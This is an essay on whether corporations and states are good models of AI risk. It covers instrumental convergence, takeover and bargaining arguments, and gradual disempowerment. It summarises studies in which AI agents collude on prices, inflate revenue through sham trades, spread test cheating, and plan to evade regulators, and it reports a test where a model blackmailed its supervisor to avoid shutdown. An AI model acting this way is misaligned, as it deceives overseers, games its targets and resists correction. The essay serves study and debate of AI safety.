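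Kuipers thought there was very little risk of robots taking over the world and worried more about corporations, which never have to die and can use their wealth to influence the laws that govern them. In the worst case, people would be subjugated, much as chickens and dairy cows are, rather than driven extinct. Kuipers did not think this was inevitable, because the law already lets companies consider people other than shareholders.

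In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. People who worry about AI often imagine a "paperclip maximiser", a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. Stross argued that every company has a hidden goal of this kind. Whatever it sells, it has to bring in revenue or go bust. If customers don't supply enough, it may try to change the world around it, as car makers did when they lobbied for laws and roads that made people need cars.

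In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017), another science fiction writer, discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought the machine behaved like a technology company in that it lacked insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it was doing was a good idea. The people who run companies have insight, but markets don't reward them for using it. He concluded that executives feared AI because they imagined it behaving as they did, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was the more serious problem.

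Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that worries about AI had not originated in Silicon Valley. It also mocked this way of arguing by finding equally neat parallels between DNA and the scientists who discovered its structure. Even if Chiang's explanation were right, AI could still be dangerous, because people can fear a real danger for a bad reason. And if technology companies do pursue growth without insight, that is a reason to worry about the AI systems they build.

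The comparison is also out of date. In 2017 Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026 about 70 percent of users had given the company's agents a task that would take a person more than an hour.

### The same argument about corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used corporations to question the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. In outline, the argument goes:

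1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, those systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe. Most goals give an agent some reason to control everything, and nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goals people want.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control of its resources.

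Grace then replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the argument for AI risk. Corporations are goal-directed because that is useful. Nobody knows how to make one care about everything people care about, and maximising revenue can serve a corporation's owners for a while before it harms everyone else. A large corporation can also draw on far more intelligence than any individual. It would follow that corporations will destroy humanity or take control of its future. They have caused serious problems, but people have been able to manage them, so the argument seems to prove too much.

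Grace called existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" and did not conclude that AI is safe. Defenders of the argument for existential risk can say that corporations consist of human beings, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. But these defenders then have to add those features to the argument and give a reason to think AI will not share them.

The record of firms weakens all three premises as applied to corporations. Firms pursue profit steadily but miss many chances to increase it. For example, some chains charged the same price for soup in every town. Grace calls such a system a pseudo-agent, and suggests that an AI told to make Walmart profitable might behave like someone trying to do that, without looking for ways to seize power. A firm's goals are also far from the worst possible, since it needs living customers. And firms have mostly faced states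 strong enough to tax and punish them.

The history of corporations is reassuring mainly about those that had a stronger power nearby. The East India Company did not, and it ended up ruling much of India.

### Why no firm has outgrown humanity

Most of Grace's critics say that firms and AI differ in how capable they can become. A firm grows mainly by hiring people, and there are always far more people outside it. Walmart's two million staff are about one in 4,000 of the world's population. A firm that size might still be dangerous if its staff worked together perfectly, but they only partly share its aims and need a lot of supervision to cooperate. AI systems can keep growing more capable as long as someone builds more chips and better models.

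However, a group's small size alone is weak protection against it. The East India Company's 260,000 soldiers were well under 1 percent of India's population, but their opponents were divided. The critics' point about coordination therefore seems stronger than their point about headcount.

Other critics look at which kinds of thinking organisations do well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from many minds working together, and from better thinking. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that firms come closest to the collective kind, but only in a limited sense. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts. Organisations gain much less when a problem is hard to divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people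 who voted on their moves over the internet.

Adding people to a firm may not produce much better ideas. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If everyone suggests one idea and the firm uses the best, the best idea's quality averages 123 with ten people, 138 with 100 and 149 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement. Real firms probably do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and the boss has to recognise the best idea. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to a professional commentator, and a committee of good human players would probably have rejected it.

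A firm can't react faster than the people in it. More staff can finish more work in a year, but a decision still has to wait until someone has read the report and thought about it. This slowness gives governments time to respond. Firms also can't redesign their employees' brains, and many ignore even simple aids to judgement, such as letting staff bet on whether a project will finish on time. A firm is often less shrewd than its best employee, who may see a better plan but fail to persuade anyone.

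These replies to Grace supply the relevant differences that the original argument left out, but the argument now requires more evidence. To threaten humanity, an AI system slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would also need to be much faster, more numerous or better coordinated than a firm. How far AI has these advantages is an empirical question.

Another objection is that Grace chose the wrong organisations. Governments are more powerful than corporations, and their record is much worse. Nazi Germany murdered six million Jews, and the Chinese government's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and came close to war in 1962. Corporations may look safer partly because governments would never let them have such weapons. Still, no government has ruled everyone. Grace's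 critics can therefore use the record of states to show that goal-driven agents cause catastrophes, but that record gives less support to the claim that such agents lead to human extinction or permanent rule by one agent.

### Speed and copying

AI systems already produce text much faster than people. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) put the output of leading agents in March 2026 at about 100 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 4,500 words a minute, or 30 times as fast as people speak. Much of the text is the agent's own working, some of it wasted, and an agent often has to wait for a program to run or a person to reply. Even so, a firm cannot get a similar increase in speed by hiring more people.

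AI companies can also copy a worker, which no firm could do before. Kuipers noted that most of a corporation's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills, so a firm that loses an excellent engineer may need years to train another. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that companies train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, but a running copy needs only a few dozen. A company that trained a model on 30,000 chips could then use them to run 1,000 copies at 30 chips each. With twice as many chips, it could run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so output might more than double.

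OpenAI's staff already use this ability heavily. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the top 1 percent of daily users inside the company regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from its coding agent, Codex, which is equivalent to at least two and a half agents running nonstop for one person. But each copy still needs chips and electricity, which someone has to own and pay for.

### Do copies cooperate?

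Copies of an AI would be much more powerful if they could work together without the losses that limit firms. In the earlier example based on Oliver Williamson's work, a firm whose managers each carried out 90 percent of their instructions could have only four layers. If they each carried out 99 percent, the firm could have 47 layers, and its size would have no practical limit.

AI agents can divide a project among themselves, but people still do much of the supervising. The investor Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If agents need help this often with their own tasks, a large team of them probably loses a good deal of accuracy. This may change quickly, because better models would make fewer mistakes at every step.

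Doing a project together is also different from cooperating against people. Two copies of the same model may work for rival companies, and each will normally try to do what its own user asked. A secret plot would be harder than a shared project because each copy would have to trust the others not to reveal it. Similarly, soldiers in many countries could overthrow the government if they all acted at once, but a plotter cannot safely find out who would join.

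Copies of one model might find it easier to collude than soldiers do, since each could predict the others by considering what it would do itself. Critics and defenders of the standard argument disagree about how likely this is. If it is unlikely, a million copies may resemble a labour market more than an army, and some of them could help people watch the rest.

### Can AI improve itself?

Firms improve their methods, but the human brain has hardly changed in the centuries since the first corporations, and a firm's staff can't design a cleverer generation of employees. AI agents, by contrast, help AI companies develop new models, though so far under human direction.

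Technology has long helped people make better technology without causing an explosion, as Grace points out, so the speed of this process matters more than whether it exists. Tunguz reports that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing power yielded only three times as many hours of work, and that OpenAI did not expect its overall progress to keep up with its measures of agents' work.

Research can also speed up less than the agents doing it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The other 20 days, perhaps spent waiting for experiments on scarce chips, stay the same. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even at that rate, a year would bring about three and a half years of progress, while a court case or a new law would take as long as before.

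### AI's share of the world's thinking

Grace also argued that the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably could not take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's computing power could do the work of about 7 million people, though only on tasks that AI could already handle. They compared the number of tokens its models could process in a day with the number that a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. 01.me later estimated that the whole world's computing power could do the work of 6.8 million people, about 0.7 percent of all knowledge workers.

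One company cannot have had more capacity than the world, so the two estimates must define a worker differently. 01.me assumed an agent that produces 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 57.6 million tokens. If a tenth of that output could replace a person, the world total would be 68 million workers, about 7 percent. Both estimates are also old for such a fast-growing industry.

If the number of AI workers started at 0.7 percent of the number of human knowledge workers, it would catch up in about seven years by doubling every year, or in four and a half years by tripling. People would have some time to learn how AI systems misbehave while those systems were still a minority. AI would presumably work mostly on tasks that people had chosen, so it could do half of the world's knowledge work without controlling half of the world's resources.

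### Which external checks would still work?

Some of the checks on firms and states would also work on AI agents, but several require an opponent that is roughly equal or slow to act.

| Check | How it limits firms or states | What it would require with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Customers switch to a better seller | Several independent AI systems, and customers who can judge them |
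| Costs of size | Head office loses control as layers multiply | Copies that misunderstand one another about as often as people do |
| Fines and damages | Breaking the law costs the firm money | An owner or developer who has money and can change the system |
| Prison | Managers fear it | A person who made or approved the decision |
| Antitrust | A court breaks up a firm or limits its conduct | Enough time for a lawsuit |
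| Deterrence | Rivals threaten to retaliate | People or other AI systems strong enough to do serious damage |

For now, people have more direct control over AI agents than over firms. An agent has no legal right to own property, and it runs on chips whose owners can switch them off. In the table, fines and prison work through these owners. But this control depends on knowing where a system is running and noticing that something is wrong. DuPont's neighbours took decades to learn what was in their water, and the case against Meta took five years to reach a ruling. An AI system that was hiding something could act thousands of times while a court considered a single motion.

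The record of alliances against strong states suggests another check, in which people rely on some AI systems to restrain others. In a simple model from their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that each AI system has a 50 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system ends up in charge, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many systems, about half will be on humanity's side, and by bargaining with the rest they might secure about half of the world's resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

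AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, and the hostile ones might be able to destroy humanity even if they were outnumbered. Safe systems might also be weaker if making them safe reduced their abilities. Rival states have often failed to unite in time against the strongest state, and AI systems that favoured humanity could make the same mistake.

### Are nation-states a fair model?

Philosophers have debated whether relations between states are a good guide to conflict between AI and humanity. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which began one such exchange, examined the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and, if they do, will destroy humanity. One reason it gave for doubting that people could prevent this is that companies will build AI workers to pursue long-term goals that benefit some people over others, which will bring the systems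 into conflict with humans.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replied that nation-states also plan for decades, put their own citizens first and come into conflict with other people, but that this alone is not a good reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Anyone predicting that would need to explain how it would happen, such as which weapons would be used and who would be likely to control them. Svarc also pointed out that wanting some power does not mean always wanting more. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but getting more is not always the best thing he can do for them.

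Cappelen and colleagues accepted the general point but saw two differences. States keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously hurt the other, and humanity might have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. Their original argument also covered thousands of years, and over such a long period states might cause human extinction too.

A small annual risk adds up over time. If states had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity would have had about a 93 percent chance of surviving the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, but would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years. The record so far cannot rule out a risk of that size. However, the risk need not stay constant, since people can make weapons safer or sign treaties, so a calculation over 3,000 years is a poor guide to what will happen.

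The lack of deterrence is a stronger objection to the comparison, because a large gap in power can remove the stronger side's reason to compromise. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, whose horses and steel weapons gave them a great advantage, though they later relied on many local allies. Svarc could still answer that an AI system without the goal of harming people would not need deterring.

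In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems whose power is closer to humanity's. Goldstein uses a model from political science in which both sides would rather bargain than fight, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100 units a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking everything, but each would lose 10 units a year to lasting damage from the war. Fighting is therefore worth 40 units a year to each side, and both would do better under any agreement that gives each more than 40.

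An agreement becomes harder to keep if one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI systems' chance of winning will rise to 80 percent next year. Fighting will then be worth 70 units a year to them, so they will accept no less, and people will get at most 30. People might rather fight now for an expected 40 a year than accept 60 this year and 30 or less in every later year. A promise by the AI systems not to demand more would solve the problem, but nobody could enforce it.

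Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems may misjudge each other's strength, because AI abilities are hard to measure. They may also struggle to agree on limits once a war has started. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or prisoners, but AI systems may have neither. Goldstein therefore recommends measuring AI abilities better, capping how fast they increase, and perhaps giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

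During its nuclear monopoly, the United States also expected to lose its advantage, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. So a side that is falling behind will not always start a war. But American leaders could expect their powerful arsenal to deter an attack even after the Soviet Union built a bomb. People might not be able to count on deterring AI systems that kept improving.

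## Would AI agents lack the restraints that firms and states retain?

At the end of chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether an AI with a lead like the one the United States had during its nuclear monopoly would also hold back from seizing power. Human organisations may decline to seize power because they value extra resources less as they gain more, do not try to maximise anything, are unsure of the outcome, coordinate badly and would have to give up a lot to do so. Bostrom argued that these restraints need not apply to an AI.

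### Staking everything on a tenfold gain

Suppose a state could stake all its territory on a 10 percent chance of ending up with ten times as much. A government would normally refuse, because losing its country would matter far more to it than gaining nine others of the same size. But Bostrom pointed out that an agent might value territory in direct proportion to its area. Such an agent would be indifferent to the gamble, because it would end up on average with 0.1 × 10 = 1 times its present territory. If the chance rose to 11 percent, it would accept.

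Most people and governments gain less from each addition than from the one before. If the value of territory rises with the square root of its area, ten times the territory is worth only about 3.2 times as much, so an agent needs at least a 32 percent chance of success before it will risk all its territory to gain ten times as much. If the value rises in proportion to area but stops rising at twice the present territory, the agent has a satiation point and needs at least a 50 percent chance.

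A commenter on *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 reading-group post by KatjaGrace, discussed the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that the country would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, whereas an AI that did not mind risk might have accepted.

An agent like this would be dangerous, but it would usually ruin itself. If it kept finding gambles with an 11 percent chance of a tenfold gain, it would take every one, and its chance of surviving three in a row would be about 1 in 750. The kind of selection Alchian described would soon remove most such agents. But an agent that survived all three gambles would have a thousand times what it started with, and the losers' gambles could harm many people.

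Firms are closer than states to an agent without human restraints. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies loses little if one fails, and may want each to take any gamble that pays on average. Managers, who would lose their jobs if the firm failed, are usually more careful. Much of a firm's caution comes from the people in it, which supports Bostrom's view that an agent without people in it could behave differently.

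### "Need not" is not "will not"

Bostrom's argument shows that an AI could lack these restraints, but not that it would. Developers can train an AI system towards particular limits and scruples by rewarding the conduct they want and adjusting the model to make that conduct more likely. Nobody can adjust a firm this directly. A board can write a code of ethics, but the firm's conduct depends on its staff, and the firm can replace employees who refuse to do something harmful. Every copy of an AI model starts with the same training, so replacing one copy with another does not get around a refusal. A user who wants a less scrupulous agent has to change its instructions, retrain it or choose a different model.

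Much of the worry about AI rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources, survival and influence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that its defenders often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
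3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Likewise, an AI that wanted power would disempower everyone to get it only if it cared very little about anything else.

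Thorstad thinks today's language models already have some of these scruples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave every living person tumours so it could test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this. It answered no and explained that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

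But a model that gives the right answer to a question may still act differently when given a task and the means to carry it out. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which one model planned to overwrite a competing model with a copy of itself, and a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests show that a model's stated scruples are weak evidence of how it will act. They do not measure how often models would do such things in ordinary use, because researchers had set up the situations to give the models a reason to misbehave.

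Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AI systems may be more likely to seek power if people keep replacing them, take the proceeds of their work and frustrate most of their goals. For this to end in catastrophe, the systems would have to want power, people would have to treat them very badly, and the two together would have to lead to disaster. If each step had a 40 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all three would be about 6 percent. A chance of a few percent is enough for their argument, because they treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that people will succeed in giving AI systems human values.

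### Would an agent with unknown goals seek power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely what is right about instrumental convergence. Tarsney treats an agent's unknown goals as if they had been drawn at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards. On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could do everything from it that it could do from the other, and more. An agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, because extra options cannot make its best option worse. Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, and so does learning something without giving anything up.

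Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. In an example adapted from Tarsney's proof, there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, and the rest are equally likely. The table shows each agent's chance of an outcome it likes.

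| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes nine outcomes and hates one | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes one outcome and hates nine | 11% | 25% |

The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so we cannot predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves more generally that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

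Satiation may not be enough to make an AI safe. An easy-to-please agent is content with almost any outcome, but it still wants enough power to prevent the one it hates. In Mearsheimer's account, states mainly want to survive, and they seek power for a similar reason. Training an AI to want little would reduce its reasons to seek power without removing them all.

Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, so most agents with a good chance of gaining it would be tempted to try, unless they already expected to do well or the attempt would require a great sacrifice. Instrumental convergence predicts fairly little in a world with many powerful agents, because seeking power there is risky and can rule out other things an agent wants,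 such as a quiet life.

Firms and states have almost never been able to take control of everything safely, so their history provides little evidence of how an agent would behave if it could.

Tarsney also considers an agent that dislikes seeking power for its own sake. If we knew nothing about an agent's preferences, we would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But developers know something about the agents they train, and they try to instill this kind of dislike. The disagreement between Bostrom and Thorstad therefore depends heavily on how well that training works, including when an agent runs a business.

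### A consultancy staffed by AI

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, define an AI organisation as a team of agents that have separate roles, communicate and work towards one goal. They gave 12 tasks both to such teams and to single agents running the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a client, in a scenario based on a real case that a US federal agency had brought. In the team version, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them wrote the final proposal.

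The other two tasks were for programmers. One was to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, while the teams' plans were better for business. Single agents refused the work more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters who did not know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal also found the teams' proposals less ethical, although their scores agreed only moderately with the grader's.

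In a blog post on the study, Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a bank asked how to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of agents proposed finding borrowers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, along with a plan to keep regulators from looking too closely.

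Shen and colleagues read the teams' messages to find out why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the whole plan. When an agent raised an ethical concern, others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Morton Thiokol similarly went around Allan McDonald when he would not approve the *Challenger* launch. But the resemblance to people may be partly superficial. A person who does part of a harmful act may feel less guilty, whereas an AI agent may ignore an ethical limit because the manager left it out of the agent's instructions.

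Shen and colleagues also tried 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that structure had little effect on the gap. The choice of model mattered much more.

| Model | Ethics gap between single agents and teams |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.92 points in consultancy, and smaller gaps in both programming tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Also large, and clearest when prompts told agents to ignore ethics |
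| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 0.3 points in consultancy, almost none for sepsis, unchanged for news |
| GPT-4.1 | No general gap, because single agents scored low too |
| GPT-5-mini | No general gap, and teams often failed to send emails correctly |

Principles written for Claude are not a fair test of OpenAI's GPT models, but a grader based on OpenAI's own published rules also found differences in only some scenarios. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

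The results for Claude Opus 4.5 support Thorstad more than Bostrom, because a better-trained model almost eliminated the average gap between single agents and teams in 11 of the 12 tasks. But some of its teams wrote very unethical plans in two consultancy scenarios. In the news task, both single agents and teams recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap between them did not shrink. A developer who tested only single agents could therefore badly misjudge how a team would behave.

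### Rival vending machines

The consultancy's agents shared a goal, but firms also deal with competitors. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation in which AI agents, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each business starts with $500, pays $2 a day and closes after ten days without paying. The agents can email one another, trade stock and send money. Their instructions are to make a profit and do not mention lying or price-fixing.

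An AI judge classified 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning here that they made a false claim, manipulated the recipient, proposed collusion or made a threat. Judges from two other companies put the share at 10 to 12 percent. In one email, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that competitors agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Each of the 20 simulated years included misaligned emails.

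Around two-thirds of these emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. The main judge examined the recorded reasoning behind 131 of them and found no stated intention to deceive in any. This does not prove the agents were honest, because the records were only summaries. But agents often failed to check their facts. They made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records.

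An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if it was short of stock or if the recipient had recently sent it a misaligned email. Either condition would raise a 12 percent chance to about 18 percent. The link with the recipient's earlier email held up in every check that Li and colleagues ran, but the link with low stock could be due to chance when the other companies' judges labelled the emails. Falling revenue made no clear difference, though only 196 emails could be used to test this.

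Agents responded to bad treatment in kind, which lends a little support to the worry of Cappelen and colleagues about how people treat AI systems, although a dispute over snacks is far less serious than a struggle with humanity. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on, perhaps because agents stopped testing one another.

Li and colleagues found that more capable models were no more likely to send misaligned emails and did not single out weaker rivals. If more capable agents generally had fewer scruples, we might expect some sign of it here. But the study compared only 12 models, and running a vending machine gives a capable agent few chances to use its advantage.

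### Selling the same coffee twice

Financial pressure had a much clearer effect in *CoffeeBench*, a 2026 study by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues. Six AI agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops in a simulated market. Eight recent models took turns running one of the roasters for 90 days, told only to maximise its net income. None traded with or wrote to the rival roaster, and the researchers saw no misconduct.

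The experimenters then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue within 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target. They said that an agent that missed the target would lose its role, and that profit and other measures were irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each could then report $30,000 of revenue, although neither would be better off.

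When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two made trades like this in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, also took part in all three of its runs as the rival, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, objecting that the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

One refusal was enough to stop the circular trade because such a trade needs a partner, whereas in the group experiment with mice one refusal rarely changed anything. In a larger market, though, GPT-6 Astra could have looked for a more willing partner, just as a company can look for another finance chief.

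Wells Fargo's staff also had high targets and feared losing their jobs, but the AI agents were much easier to correct. Adding one sentence to their instructions, forbidding fraud or warning of an audit, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then tried to reach the target in legitimate ways, such as selling coffee below cost. No bank could expect one more line in its staff handbook to change behavior so completely. However, the person who writes an agent's instructions often wants the revenue and can leave that sentence out.

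Changing the accounting rules worked less well. With a target for net income instead of revenue, inflated trades took place in 6 of 12 runs. When the simulation marked unsold stock down to market prices at the end, they took place in only one run. But two copies of GPT-6 Astra found another method, which was to stop selling their best coffee to shops and sell it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed.

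### Cheating that spreads

An agent's restraint can also depend on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among those that saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

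An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents that then saw the rejected code in the record cheated too. The rejected code may have shown them a method they had not thought of. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But most agents ignored a single warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

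Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models may still not be reliably honest, since Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models most inclined to propose price-fixing in the vending simulation. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The agents had the same training whether they worked alone or in a team, and their instructions still prohibited cheating. A model's restraint can therefore hold in one setting and fail in another, as people's can. But the habit of cheating faded quickly in some conditions. When Vaid gave a new problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes, the fresh agent cheated hardly more often than usual.

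### Nothing to take over

These simulations provide much better evidence about whether agents obey rules than about whether they would seek power. A coffee roaster could buy one equipment upgrade but could not take over its rival. No vending business could change the law or raise an army. None of the agents tried to control more than a small market, but given these limits, we cannot count that as restraint. On Tarsney's account, instrumental convergence is also least predictive for agents surrounded by rivals of similar strength.

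The researchers also set the goals. GPT-6 Astra inflated its revenue after reading that only revenue would count, and stopped when told not to commit fraud. An AI that seized power would probably have to defy such instructions. Someone who exaggerates sales to keep a job would not necessarily join a coup, so cheating is only weak evidence that AI agents would try to take over.

Good behaviour in these tests is also limited evidence. If a model behaves properly in all 84 of 84 cases, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.5 percent, by the usual statistical standard. That would be a good record for a programmer, but it would be much less reassuring if thousands of copies of the model each had a real opportunity to take control of something important, because only one might need to succeed.

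## What changes if AI replaces the people inside firms and states?

None of the agents in these simulations tried to take over anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of firms and states even if no AI system tries to take it from them. Firms and states have always needed people to work, buy, fight and pay taxes. This has given them a reason to keep those people reasonably well off, but AI could remove that reason.

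### A restraint nobody designed

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed.
3. If AI does the work, nobody needs people as much, and their deliberate acts lose force too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace everyone.
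4. Markets and governments already reward some harmful conduct, such as selling cigarettes, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep elsewhere. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker rules.
6. People could eventually lose influence over almost everything, and perhaps even the means to feed themselves.

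Being needed matters so much in this argument because most people get their money by working, and companies sell coffee to people because those people can pay for it. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. States similarly depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights, even if its leaders care little about either.

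People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose households spend 70 units in an economy of 100. If AI expands the economy to 1,000 units and households spend 140, they can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending falls from 70 to 14 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

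Competition could push firms and states to replace people with AI even if no manager wants to. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state's leaders may fear falling behind a rival if they keep human officers.

### Does being needed protect people?

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed, since a ruler who needs workers can treat them well but can also stop them from leaving. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which made the surviving workers more valuable. In England their wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe landlords tied peasants more tightly to the land over the next few centuries.

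Some people also do well without being needed. Pensioners in rich democracies seldom work or fight, yet governments spend heavily on them. Pensioners vote, and younger voters expect to be old one day. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners could still vote, but they would no longer have working relatives whom the state had to avoid angering.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which draws its income from sources such as oil sales instead of taxing its citizens. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed that concept in *The Rentier State* (1987). A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and so has less reason to give citizens a say in government.

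Political scientists have tested this idea, usually in research on the "resource curse". In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after accounting for income. But countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oilfields from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profits. This fits the theory, though dividing the data after seeing earlier results makes it easier to find a pattern.

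Laura Paler tested the mechanism more directly in an Indonesian district in 2013. People she led to think of government money as their own taxes were more willing to monitor how officials spent it than people who thought of it as a windfall.

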